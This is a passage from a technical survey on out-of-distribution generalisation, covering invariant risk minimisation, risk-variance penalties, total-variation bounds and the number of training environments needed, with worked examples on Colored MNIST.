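$$T=\max_{h\in\Gamma}\Bigl\{\bigl[R_{\text{test}}(h)-R^*_{\text{test}}\bigr]-\bigl[R_{\text{train}}(h)-R^*_{\text{train}}\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

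where $R^*$ is the lowest risk in $\Gamma$. It follows immediately that every $h$ in $\Gamma$ has

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+R^*_{\text{test}}-R^*_{\text{train}}+T.$$

The measure takes labels into account and covers only classifiers that training might plausibly produce, so it can be far smaller than the total variation distance. It takes the worst case over these classifiers because a developer with only training labels cannot tell them apart.

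To estimate how well a trained network's features transfer, Zhang and colleagues kept the features fixed and searched near the learned classifier for another whose performance differs as much as possible across environments. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as selecting the pair of environments with the largest error gap. The search uses test labels, so it evaluates features after training. It can show that features do not transfer, but failing to find such a classifier does not prove that they do.

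They applied it to five training methods on four image datasets, the largest with nearly half a million satellite images. The methods included domain-adversarial training and *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises average loss on the pooled training data. On PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, the search started from a network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images. It found a nearby classifier with about the same accuracy in a training environment but test accuracy more than 30 points lower. For domain-adversarial training on another dataset, accuracy fell by about 2 points in a training environment and about 10 points at test.

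These results concern classifiers found by adversarial search, which ordinary training might never reach. Still, the results show that good training performance on the learned features leaves test performance largely undetermined. SD and CORAL did better. CORAL aligns the correlations between features across environments, so some forms of feature matching passed the test that domain-adversarial training failed.

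Zhang and colleagues also measured the label TV between each pair of the four styles in PACS. It ranges from 0.11 between art and photos to 0.37 between photos and sketches. By the lower bound, a network whose features for photos and sketches matched perfectly would have error rates on the two styles that sum to at least 0.37.

Their own training method runs the adversarial search during training and changes the features to reduce the gap it finds between training environments. It performed well on all four datasets, whereas CORAL and SD did less well on two of them, but it needs many extra optimisation steps and some tuning. It also has a stricter goal than invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Zhang and colleagues want the near-optimal classifiers to transfer as well, because finite data and imperfect optimisation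 rarely lead to the exact optimum.

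## Invariant risk minimisation

Features can have the same distribution in two environments but relate differently to the label. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) addresses this difference. It requires labelled data from at least two training environments and a record of which environment each example came from, but no data from the test environment.

### The two-level objective

Let $\Phi$ be the map from an input to its representation, and $w$ a classifier that predicts the label from that representation. The objective that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed is

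$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint allows only pairs in which $w$ is the best classifier for those features in each environment separately. The outer minimisation picks the allowed pair with the lowest total training risk. Under squared error or logarithmic loss, the best prediction depends only on the average label given the features. The constraint therefore holds exactly when each feature value has the same average label in every environment where it occurs.

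The two-bit version of Colored MNIST has labels −1 and 1. The average label of a red image is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so no classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The average label of a high digit is 0.5 in both. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors satisfy the constraint here: the digit predictor from earlier, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5, and one that always outputs 0. IRM selects the digit predictor because its risk is lower.

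The objective is hard to optimise because checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ already means finding the best classifier in every environment.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\Bigl[R_e(\Phi)+\kappa\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

$\Phi(x)$ is now the prediction itself, and the classifier $w$ is a single number that multiplies it and stays fixed at 1. The gradient is the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ would change if someone scaled all predictions up slightly. It is zero when no small rescaling would lower the risk. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the penalty counts compared with the training risk. (Most papers write $\lambda$ for this weight, which here already stands for sensitivity.)

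A more obvious penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it for linear models because the distance grows as $\Phi$ comes closer to dropping an unstable feature, so gradient descent moves in the wrong direction. If $\Phi$ shrinks the feature to a hundredth of its size, for example, the best classifier multiplies it by a hundred to compensate. The gradient penalty changes smoothly and reaches zero when the feature is gone.

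With half the squared error, the gradient in environment $e$ is $\mathbb{E}_e[(\Phi-Y)\Phi]$. A predictor that outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green has gradients of −0.07 and 0.07 in the two Colored MNIST training environments, and its risks add up to 0.51. The digit predictor's gradients are both zero, but its risks add up to 0.75. Since the color predictor's squared gradients add up to only 0.0098, the digit predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective only if $\kappa$ exceeds about 24. With a small $\kappa$, IRMv1 is close to ordinary training.

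### Zero penalty with high sensitivity

A developer could instead penalise sensitivity directly. This would reduce the first term of the sensitivity bound, but it requires knowing which variables are environment-specific and how changing only those variables affects the loss. On the two-bit data, that means flipping the colour and recomputing the loss. IRMv1 needs only the environment labels, but its penalty doesn't measure sensitivity. For example, a predictor that outputs 1 or −1 depending on the digit has zero sensitivity, but its gradient is 0.5 in both environments because smaller outputs would lower its risk.

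A predictor can also have zero penalty and high sensitivity. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether IRMv1 could accept a predictor that is not invariant, and Kamath and colleagues found one. In their example the label noise is 10% instead of 25%, and colour disagrees with the label at rates of 0.20 and 0.25 in the two training environments. Consider predictors that output $u$ when digit and colour both point to label 1 and $v$ when only the digit does, with the signs reversed in the other two cases. In an environment where colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$, the gradient is zero when

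$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,u^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,v^2=(0.9-\beta)\,u+(\beta-0.1)\,v.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so an equation that holds in two environments holds in all of them. Comparing the coefficients of $\beta$ gives

$$(v-u)\bigl[0.8\,(u+v)-1\bigr]=0.$$

If $u=v$, the remaining terms give 0 or 0.8, which are the two invariant predictors. But $u+v=1.25$ also works, and then $u$ and $v$ are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. Of these four solutions, the one with $u=0.956$ has the lowest training risk, so IRMv1 approaches it as $\kappa$ grows.

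| | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when both bits point to label 1 | 0.938 | 0.800 | 0.956 |
| Output when only the digit does | 0.446 | 0.800 | 0.294 |
| Risk in the training environments | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.15 and 0.17 |
| Risk when colour disagrees at rate 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0 | 1.07 |

Increasing the penalty thus raises the sensitivity from 0.83 to 1.07 and makes the test risk worse than under ERM. More training environments do not help if their average $\beta$ is below about 0.29, because the flawed predictor has zero penalty in all of them and a lower average risk. The failure comes from restricting the classifier to a single multiplier. If the classifier could assign any output to each of the four values of $\Phi$, it could improve on these predictions, and the best choice would differ between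 environments, so this representation does not satisfy the constraint in exact IRM.

All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, which are wrong 10% of the time, so the problem affects only their confidence. Repeating the algebra with label noise $\alpha$ shows that solutions with $u\ne v$ exist only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. The original dataset has label noise of 0.25, and IRMv1 with a very large $\kappa$ does find the digit predictor there.

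Finite samples cause a different problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 would succeed and changed their noise and colour rates by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. Requiring all gradients to be exactly zero then leads to the predictor that always outputs 0. In practice, $\kappa$ therefore has to be large enough to exclude colour and small enough to tolerate sampling error, and they report that no principled way to choose it was known.

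### Penalising differences in risk

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. Its method V-REx minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_e\bigl(R_e(\Phi)\bigr),$$

where the variance is over the risks of the training environments. This is closely related to the range of risks in the environment-mix bound. With two environments, the variance is exactly a quarter of the squared range. With $m$ environments, the range is at most $\sqrt{2m\,\mathrm{Var}}$, so the bound becomes

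$$|R_v-R_w|\le\mathrm{TV}(v,w)\,\sqrt{2m\,\mathrm{Var}_e(R_e)}.$$

Zero variance therefore guarantees that no reweighting of the training environments changes the risk. The paper's original objective, MM-REx, goes beyond reweighting by minimising the worst-case risk over weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. Negative weights extend the differences between training environments beyond the range that the developer observed.

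Colored MNIST shows why this can work. The distribution of digit, colour and label is linear in the disagreement rate, so the test distribution equals 8 times the training distribution with rate 0.2 minus 7 times the one with rate 0.1. Combining the colour rule's training risks in the same way gives its true test risk, $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$. The environment-mix inequality also still holds if half the sum of absolute weight differences replaces the TV. Here that half-sum is 7.5, and multiplying it by the risk range of 0.1 gives 0.75, which equals the true gap. A predictor with equal risks in the two training environments would have the same risk in the test environment. But this depends on the test environment lying on the line through the training environments, and many changes to the data would move it off that line.

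V-REx also avoids the failure in the example with 10% noise. For the predictors above, the risk changes with $\beta$ at the rate $(v-u)[0.4(u+v)-1]$. The risks are therefore equal only if $u=v$ or $u+v=2.5$, and the digit predictor has the lowest risk among the predictors that meet either condition.

V-REx handles unequal noise poorly. In the earlier regression example, the best invariant rule has squared errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx gives it a penalty of $25\,\kappa$, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is zero. A large $\kappa$ could push the model toward equally bad predictions in both environments, a drawback that the V-REx paper acknowledges. However, V-REx can provide some protection against covariate shift, where IRM has nothing to correct because the relation between inputs and label is already stable. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) noted that V-REx lacked a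 theoretical justification. They analysed a slightly different variance penalty and derived a way to set its weight.

### Results on Colored MNIST

The first results for IRM, from 2019, are averages over ten runs. The greyscale model cannot see colour.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
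| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 reduced the environment gap from 70 percentage points to 4 and came within about 8 points of the 75% accuracy ceiling set by the label noise. Its predictions were still not perfectly invariant. The comparison with ERM favoured IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's training settings by accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, and chose ERM's settings arbitrarily.

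Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings for each method, using squared error. IRMv1 still had clearly lower test losses than ERM. However, picking the run with the lowest training objective would have given a model with a higher test loss than one that always outputs 0. On images with 10% label noise, the two methods had similar test losses, although the exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse. Its disadvantage was more apparent in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

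*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares methods by risk on two variants of Colored MNIST. The figures appear to be logarithmic losses, since the oracle's 0.57 on the first variant is close to the 0.562 calculated earlier for a predictor that uses only the digit. MRI is the paper's alternative to IRM. The table gives results from both training procedures that the paper used for IRMv1, and from the better of the two for MRI.

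| | First variant, train | First variant, test | Second variant, train | Second variant, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| ERM | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, procedure PM | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, procedure ALM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI, procedure ALM | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A model that always predicts 50% has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 probably reached this useless solution under the first procedure. The second procedure did better on the second variant, but its test risk was still about twice the oracle's. The choice of optimiser evidently mattered as much as the objective.

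Outside such constructed datasets, the case for IRM is weaker. Kamath and colleagues cite experiments in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM with modern networks and data augmentation performs as well as the best specialised methods. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ERM might do well when people label images by looking at them, because the label then depends on the image in much the same way everywhere, so the relation that IRM is meant to stabilise hardly changes. They expected invariance to be more useful when the label comes from elsewhere, for example when a model predicts a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray.

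### Which part of the risk IRM controls

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, split the test risk into parts that different methods control. Let $f_s$ be the best predictor on the features $\Phi$ in training environment $s$, and let $t$ be the test environment. With the logarithmic loss,

$$R_t(f_s\circ\Phi)=R_s(f_s\circ\Phi)+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}+\delta_H}_{\text{conditional label divergence}}+\underbrace{\mu}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

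The KL term is the divergence from the test label distribution to the training one, given the features. The term $\delta_H$ is the change in label entropy given the features, where entropy is the lowest logarithmic loss that any predictor can reach. Both terms are averaged over test features. The term $\mu$ is the change in average entropy when the feature distribution moves from training to test but the training relation between features and labels stays fixed.

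A predictor that uses only colour has a training risk of 0.423 on the pooled Colored MNIST data. At test, the KL term is 1.399, and $\delta_H$ is −0.098 because colour predicts the label slightly better in the reversed environment once the reversal is known. Half the images are red in both environments, so $\mu$ is 0. Adding these three terms to the training risk gives 1.724, the exact test risk. For a predictor that uses only the digit, all three terms are zero.

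Wu and colleagues bound the covariate shift with TV:

$$\mu\le\rho\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_Z,Q_Z),$$

where $\rho$ is the largest entropy at any feature value. This is the basic inequality applied to the entropy, which is never negative. The inequality also allows the range of the entropy in place of $\rho$, which can be much smaller. For the digit feature on Colored MNIST, $\rho$ is 0.562 but the range is 0.

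Domain-adversarial training reduces the TV in this bound and ignores the conditional label divergence. IRM does the opposite. With several training environments, Wu and colleagues obtain

$$\max_e R_t(f_e\circ\Phi)\le\max_e R_e(f_e\circ\Phi)+\max_{e,e'}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}+\delta_H+\mu\bigr]+d_\Phi,$$

where the bracket compares pairs of training environments. The last term is the *predictor adaptation gap*. To calculate it, one compares the test environment with a training environment $e'$ and takes the largest increase in risk for any of the predictors $f_e$, then chooses the $e'$ that makes this increase smallest. The bound follows from applying the exact decomposition between $e$ and $e'$ and adding the step from $e'$ to the test environment.

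When the classifier is unrestricted, the IRM constraint makes the KL divergence and $\delta_H$ zero between training environments, but it does not control $\mu$ or the adaptation gap. On Colored MNIST, the adaptation gap is about 1.54 for colour and 0 for the digit, so the constraint happens to remove the features with the large gap. Checking whether it has removed the right features requires test data, whatever the training method.

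Wu and colleagues describe a case where the constraint does not help. The representation contains the correct feature and one extra bit, which is 0 on every training input and 1 on every test input. The classifier outputs the correct score, −1 or 1, plus twice the extra bit. It makes no errors in any training environment, and the relation between features and label is the same in all of them. At test it never outputs a negative score, so its error rate is 50% if the classes are equally common. Wu and colleagues call this *distribution memorisation*. Unlimited data from the training environments would not prevent it, but a smaller class of representations could.

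They also trained IRM on a version of Colored MNIST in which low digits were common in one training environment and rare in the other. Test accuracy fell as this imbalance increased, and they attribute the drop to covariate shift in the representation. But if the label noise was the same for all digits, $\mu$ is zero for the true digit feature, however much the digit frequencies differ between environments. The drop would then have to come from the features the network learned.

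### When IRM has a proven advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives conditions under which the invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk. With squared error, the mean and variance of the label given the stable features must be the same in every environment, and in at least one environment the stable features must contain all the input's information about the label. No predictor can have a risk below the variance in that environment, and the invariant predictor has exactly this risk in every environment, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. On Colored MNIST, the required environment is the one where colour disagrees with the label half the time.

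Whether training finds this predictor depends on the kind of shift. Under pure covariate shift, ERM and IRM converge to the same solution. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ and a loss of at most $L$, the paper proves that ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1-\eta$ once the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\eta}.$$

The requirement for IRM has a 4 in place of the 2, plus a second condition that does not depend on the size of the class. For a million candidates and a failure rate of 5%, replacing the 2 with a 4 increases the number of examples required by about 4%, so neither method has a real advantage.

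ERM and IRM differ when the input contains an effect of the label, or when a hidden cause influences both the label and an input feature. For linear models with enough diverse environments, and under further conditions on the class of models, the paper proves that a version of IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal coefficients, using a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. ERM keeps using the unstable feature even with unlimited data, so IRM's advantage here is that it converges to a better predictor. The paper does not show that IRM needs fewer examples to reach the same predictor. A similar result holds for polynomial models.

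Experiments with 1,000 to 60,000 images agreed with the theory. IRM and ERM performed similarly under covariate shift, and IRM did better on the three datasets where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. But when colour and label just shared a hidden cause, IRM's error rate was 0.45, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 0.7.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reaches more pessimistic conclusions. In its model of the data, solving the linear problem exactly recovers the best invariant predictor only under certain conditions, and more often fails to. Under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only unstable features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant one, so IRM would choose it. For non-linear models, the paper constructs a classifier that achieves an almost optimal objective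 but relies on unstable features for most test inputs. Its accuracy is worse than chance when the test environment differs enough from the training environments.

If several invariant predictors exist, even exact IRM with the right constraint can choose one that has a higher risk than another in a new environment. In the earlier example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor's risk depends on how often its input is 0, while a second has a constant risk of 0.47. If that input is 0 less than a third of the time in every training environment, IRM chooses the first predictor, whose risk can rise to 0.50 in other environments.

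### The other meaning of total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, use "total variation" for a property of a function. For a differentiable function $f$, it is the integral of the size of its gradient,

$$\int|\nabla f(x)|\,dx.$$

The total variation of a function of one variable is the sum of the sizes of its rises and falls. Suppose we multiply the outputs of the digit predictor on Colored MNIST by a number $w$. As $w$ goes from 0 to 2, the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and then rises back to 0.5, so its total variation over that interval is 0.25. This calculation involves one distribution and one function, and the result can be arbitrarily large for other functions. The total-variation distance used in the bounds compares two distributions and never exceeds 1.

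The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty connects IRM to total variation. Lai and Wang treat the classifier $w$ as varying with the environment. Under their conditions, the penalty becomes the average of $|\nabla_w R|^2$ over these classifiers, which is a squared form of total variation. Engineers have long minimised similar quantities to remove noise from images, and here the differences between environments correspond to the noise. One condition is that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier, not through the features. This assumes that the representation is already invariant, which is what IRM is meant to achieve.

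This kind of penalty can be small when the distance between environments is large. If a predictor always outputs 0, multiplying its output by $w$ changes nothing, so the penalty is zero even if the environments have no outcome in common. The variation of the risk therefore cannot replace TV in the basic inequality.

Lai and Wang also propose a new penalty, which squares the average gradient size instead of averaging the squares. If the gradient has size 1 in one of two environments and 0 in the other, the original penalty is 0.5 and the new one is 0.25. If it has size 0.5 in both, each penalty is 0.25. The new penalty therefore penalises a few abrupt changes less heavily, and Lai and Wang argue that it favours a risk that stays constant over large groups of environments. They report competitive results on several benchmarks.

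## From training environments to unseen ones

On Colored MNIST, the range of the colour rule's risk grew from 0.1 to 0.8 when the test environment was included with the training environments. Sensitivity measured on training data can likewise underestimate $\lambda(h)$, which also covers values of the environment-specific variables that never occur in training. A guarantee for unseen environments therefore has to assume a limit on how much the risk range or the sensitivity can grow beyond its training value.

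### How much variation can grow

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this assumption as a single function. They call any number computed from the input a feature, and define the *variation* of a feature $\phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ as the largest TV between its distributions for the same label:

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E})=\max_{y}\max_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}}\mathrm{TV}\bigl(P_e(\phi|y),P_{e'}(\phi|y)\bigr).$$

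A feature's *informativeness* measures how well it separates the labels. With two labels, it is the smallest TV, over all environments, between the feature's distributions for the two labels. With more labels, it is the average of this quantity over all pairs. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour has variation 0.1 and informativeness 0.6, while the digit has variation 0 and informativeness 0.5.

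An *expansion function* $s$ limits how much variation can grow. It satisfies

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}})\le s\bigl(V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}})\bigr)$$

for every feature whose informativeness in training reaches some threshold. The function has to be increasing, with $s(x)\ge x$, and it has to approach 0 as $x$ does. An informative feature that hardly varies in training can then hardly vary anywhere.

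For Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues prove that the expansion function can be linear. Its slope is the range of colour's disagreement rates with the label across all environments divided by the range in training, or 0.8/0.1 = 8. The proof works because, for a given label, every feature's distribution is a mixture of its distributions on red and green images, and only the proportions change between environments. But the slope depends on the test environment's rate, which a developer doesn't know. If the two training environments were identical, colour would have no variation in training but a lot at test, so no expansion function would exist.

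The threshold excludes features that carry no information about the label, which can be constant in training but vary arbitrarily at test. Ye and colleagues examined about 2 million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, a dataset of images in four styles. Without a threshold, some features that barely varied in training varied widely at test, and no expansion function fit the data. With a threshold of 0.15 or more they could fit one, and higher thresholds gave flatter curves. However, drawing the curve requires data from the test environment. An expansion function exists for any finite set of features unless one of them has zero variation in training and more than zero at test, so the steepness of the curve matters more than its existence.

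### The upper and lower bounds

A network computes $d$ features and passes them to a classifier, which may combine them. A combination can vary a lot between environments even if each feature varies little. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability for either label, but always agree in one environment and always disagree in the other. Each feature alone has zero variation, but their sum has variation 1. Ye and colleagues therefore use $V$, the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features, with squared weights that add up to 1.

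Their main theorem bounds the increase in the worst risk when unseen environments join the training environments:

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R_e-\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e\le K\,s(V)^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}.$$

The loss has to lie between 0 and some maximum, and all labels have to be equally common in every environment. In every environment, the features' length, raised to the power of a number $\alpha$, has to average less than a limit $M_1$, which rules out heavy tails. A similar integral of the density's Fourier transform has to stay below $M_2$, which rules out rough densities. The constant $K$ depends on these limits, $\alpha$, $d$ and the maximum loss.

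The proof starts from the basic inequality, which leaves the TV between the joint feature distributions for each label. The assumptions limit this distance only for weighted sums, one at a time. Together these sums determine the Fourier transform of the joint density, but turning the transform back into a density adds up errors over a $d$-dimensional volume. The proof considers features only up to a length $r_1$ and frequencies up to $r_2$, which leaves an error of the order of

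$$r_1^d r_2^d\,s(V)+r_1^d r_2^{-\alpha}+r_1^{-\alpha}.$$

If we choose $r_2$ so that the first two terms are equal, each becomes $r_1^d\,s(V)^{\alpha/(\alpha+d)}$. Choosing $r_1$ so that the third term also equals this gives the exponent in the theorem.

This rate is very slow. Suppose the variation is 0.01, the expansion function is $s(x)=x$ and $\alpha=2$. Then the factor multiplying $K$ is 0.32 for two features and 0.88 for ten. With ten features, halving the factor requires reducing $s(V)$ by a factor of $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. The constant $K$ can also be large. For two independent standard normal features and a loss between 0 and 1, the proof gives a $K$ of about 75. The bound is then about 24, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

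Ye and colleagues note that normal distributions allow a large $\alpha$, which brings the exponent close to 1. But the limits $M_1$ and $M_2$ also grow with $\alpha$. For ten standard normal features and $\alpha=100$, the factor falls to 0.022 while $K$ exceeds $10^{16}$.

The theorem sets the threshold at the informativeness of the least informative weighted sum of features. If two classes have normally distributed features of equal spread, a weighted sum with the same mean in both classes cannot distinguish them. Such a sum exists whenever there are at least two features, so the threshold is zero, and no expansion function fitted Office-Home at that threshold.

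A linear final layer avoids most of these problems. When a two-class model compares one weighted sum with a cut-off, that sum is a feature. If the two labels are equally common, the basic inequality therefore limits the increase in worst error rate to $s$ evaluated at the sum's variation. Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for several classes, without the conditions on tails and smoothness, provided the loss is a sum of terms, one for each model output. For the colour rule on Colored MNIST, the two-class limit is $s(0.1)=0.8$, and the worst error rate rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

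Their lower bound shows that this dependence on $s$ is sometimes unavoidable. For the 0–1 loss and any expansion function whose slope at zero is finite and above 1, they construct a problem where the classifier that does best in training, among those with a given small variation $V$, has a gap of at least a constant times $s(V)$. The problem has one stable feature and one unstable feature. For a given label, the unstable feature's mean is positive in one training environment and negative in the other, and it is further from zero in the unseen environments.

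The lower bound measures variation with a symmetric form of KL divergence, while the upper bounds use TV, so they can't be compared directly. In the lower bound's construction, however, the gap is proportional to the weight on the unstable feature, and so is the TV variation when that weight is small. The example therefore agrees with the linear rate in TV for a linear final layer, but it doesn't show that the much slower general rate is necessary.

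### Choosing models by their variation

Ye and colleagues also used variation to choose among trained models. They scored each model by its validation accuracy minus a multiple of its average feature variation across the training environments. They set the multiple to the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of variation, both calculated over models within 10 percentage points of the best validation accuracy.

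The experiment used three image datasets with four environments each. Each environment in turn served as the unseen one, giving 12 cases. For each case, 200 networks were trained with varying settings and five methods, including ERM and IRM. The table compares the average test accuracy of networks chosen by validation accuracy alone with that of networks chosen by the combined score.

| Dataset | Validation accuracy alone | With variation | Difference in points |
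|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 |

The combined score chose a better model in nine cases, the same model or an equally accurate one in two, and a slightly worse one in the last. The improvement reached almost 4 points when the unseen environment was art in Office-Home. These results suggest that variation provides information that validation accuracy does not, but they do not confirm the general theorem. The networks had 2,048 features, which makes the theorem's factor practically 1, and the score uses the average variation of single features instead of the largest variation over weighted sums of features.

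### Counting environments for linear models

Using an expansion function means assuming that unstable features can be detected in training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* calculates how many training environments IRM needs to detect them. In the paper's model, each environment has stable features, whose distribution given the label never changes, and $d_e$ unstable ones. The unstable features are normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the label and the environment. The developer has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

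If the inputs and the representation are linear functions of these features, exact IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when $E>d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses unstable features and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

An example with two unstable features and two environments shows why. Suppose the features have variance 1 and their means for label 1 are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for label −1. The sum of the two features, divided by $\sqrt2$, has mean 2.12 for label 1 in both environments. Its relation to the label is therefore the same in both, and it satisfies the IRM constraint although neither feature does alone.

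When the labels are equally common, this sum predicts the label with an error rate of 1.7%. A stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 has an error rate of 15.9%. The best combination of the two has an error rate of 1.0%, so IRM selects it. In a new environment with means (−2, −1), this combination is wrong 93% of the time. A third training environment would rule out the sum unless its two means also added up to 3. In general, a misleading weighted sum has $d_e$ adjustable weights and must satisfy one equation per environment, so excluding all such sums takes more than $d_e$ environments.

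An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about 100 environments when 10 of 100 features are stable, and the newer result reduces this to 91. PACS has far fewer, with three training environments when the fourth is used for testing. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count, since it has two training environments and only one unstable feature.

### A predictor that looks invariant in training

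Non-linear representations are harder to control, because a network can behave differently in regions with no training data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs such a representation by placing a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each training environment. The representation passes on only the stable features inside these balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier uses the unstable features as ERM would.

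In high dimensions, the balls can contain almost all training data while covering little else. With 1,000 unstable features of variance 1, a typical input lies about 32 units from its mean, and a ball of radius 39 contains all but about 3 in $10^{14}$ inputs. The predictor therefore has a negligible IRM penalty and matches the best invariant predictor on any realistic training set. In a new environment where every feature's mean is one standard deviation from each ball's centre, a typical input lies about 45 units from a centre. Almost all inputs are outside the balls, so the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of inputs.

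This predictor's sensitivity is essentially zero on the training data, but $\lambda(h)$ is large because it includes values outside the balls. The predictor's score also hardly varies in training but varies widely at test, so an expansion function can be gentle only if the allowed features exclude scores like this one. The construction does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor. A limit on how abruptly the representation can change might exclude it, but the IRM objective has no such limit. The paper concludes that IRM is reliable here only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should work about as well.

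### Environments drawn at random

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about how each feature changes. In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) assume that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, and ask whether a representation that is nearly invariant in training will stay nearly invariant in *most* new environments.

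The reasoning resembles that for ordinary finite samples, with environments in place of examples. Suppose a candidate predictor fails in more than 10% of environments. It passes in all $m$ training environments with probability less than $0.9^m$. With 1,000 candidates and 94 training environments, there is a less than 5% chance that any candidate with such a high failure rate passes in all of them. Parulekar and colleagues extend this argument to infinitely many linear predictors by bounding the VC dimension of the set of pass-or-fail rules that these predictors define.

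Their data come from linear equations between $n$ variables and the label. Environments may change these equations, except the one that produces the label. For the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\eta$ and allow failure in at most a share $\xi$ of new environments, the required number of training environments is of the order of

$$\frac{n^4+\ln(1/\eta)}{\xi}.$$

For ten variables and $\xi=0.1$, the first term alone is 100,000. If environments differ only by fixing the values of $k$ known variables, $k^4$ replaces $n^4$, and the term is 810 when $k=3$. The guarantee is weaker with finite samples from each environment, because a representation that passes at one tolerance in training is then certain to pass only at twice that tolerance in unseen environments.

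The following example shows why the guarantees aim to cover most environments rather than all. A chain of variables starts with the value 1. In each environment, every later variable is independently set to 0 with probability one half, and otherwise copies its predecessor. The last variable is 1 only if none of them is set to 0. With 20 links, that happens in about one environment in a million, so the rule "always predict 0" appears perfect until it is tested in such an environment. A guarantee for most environments allows this exception. Ruling out the rule would require a number of environments that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

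In a simulation with seven variables and between 3 and 20 training environments, most of the nearly invariant sets of features stayed nearly invariant in most of 100 new environments. The share was lower when the new environments came from a different source, which randomly flipped the signs of the equations' coefficients. By the basic inequality, if the TV between the two sources of environments is $\tau$, the probability of failure rises by at most $\tau$. But the guarantee covers only whether a predictor's coefficients remain close to optimal, not how large its risk is.

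### Training environments that are far apart

If a feature's instability has to show up in training, training environments that differ more should be more useful. Zheng and Teng (2026) claim in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that larger differences help even ERM, which ignores environment labels. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with disagreement rates of 0.1 and 0.2, as in the original, and then with 0.1 and 0.5.

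| Accuracy | Trained on 0.1 and 0.2 | Trained on 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM at rate 0.1 | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| ERM at rate 0.9 (unseen) | 28.3% | 49.5% |
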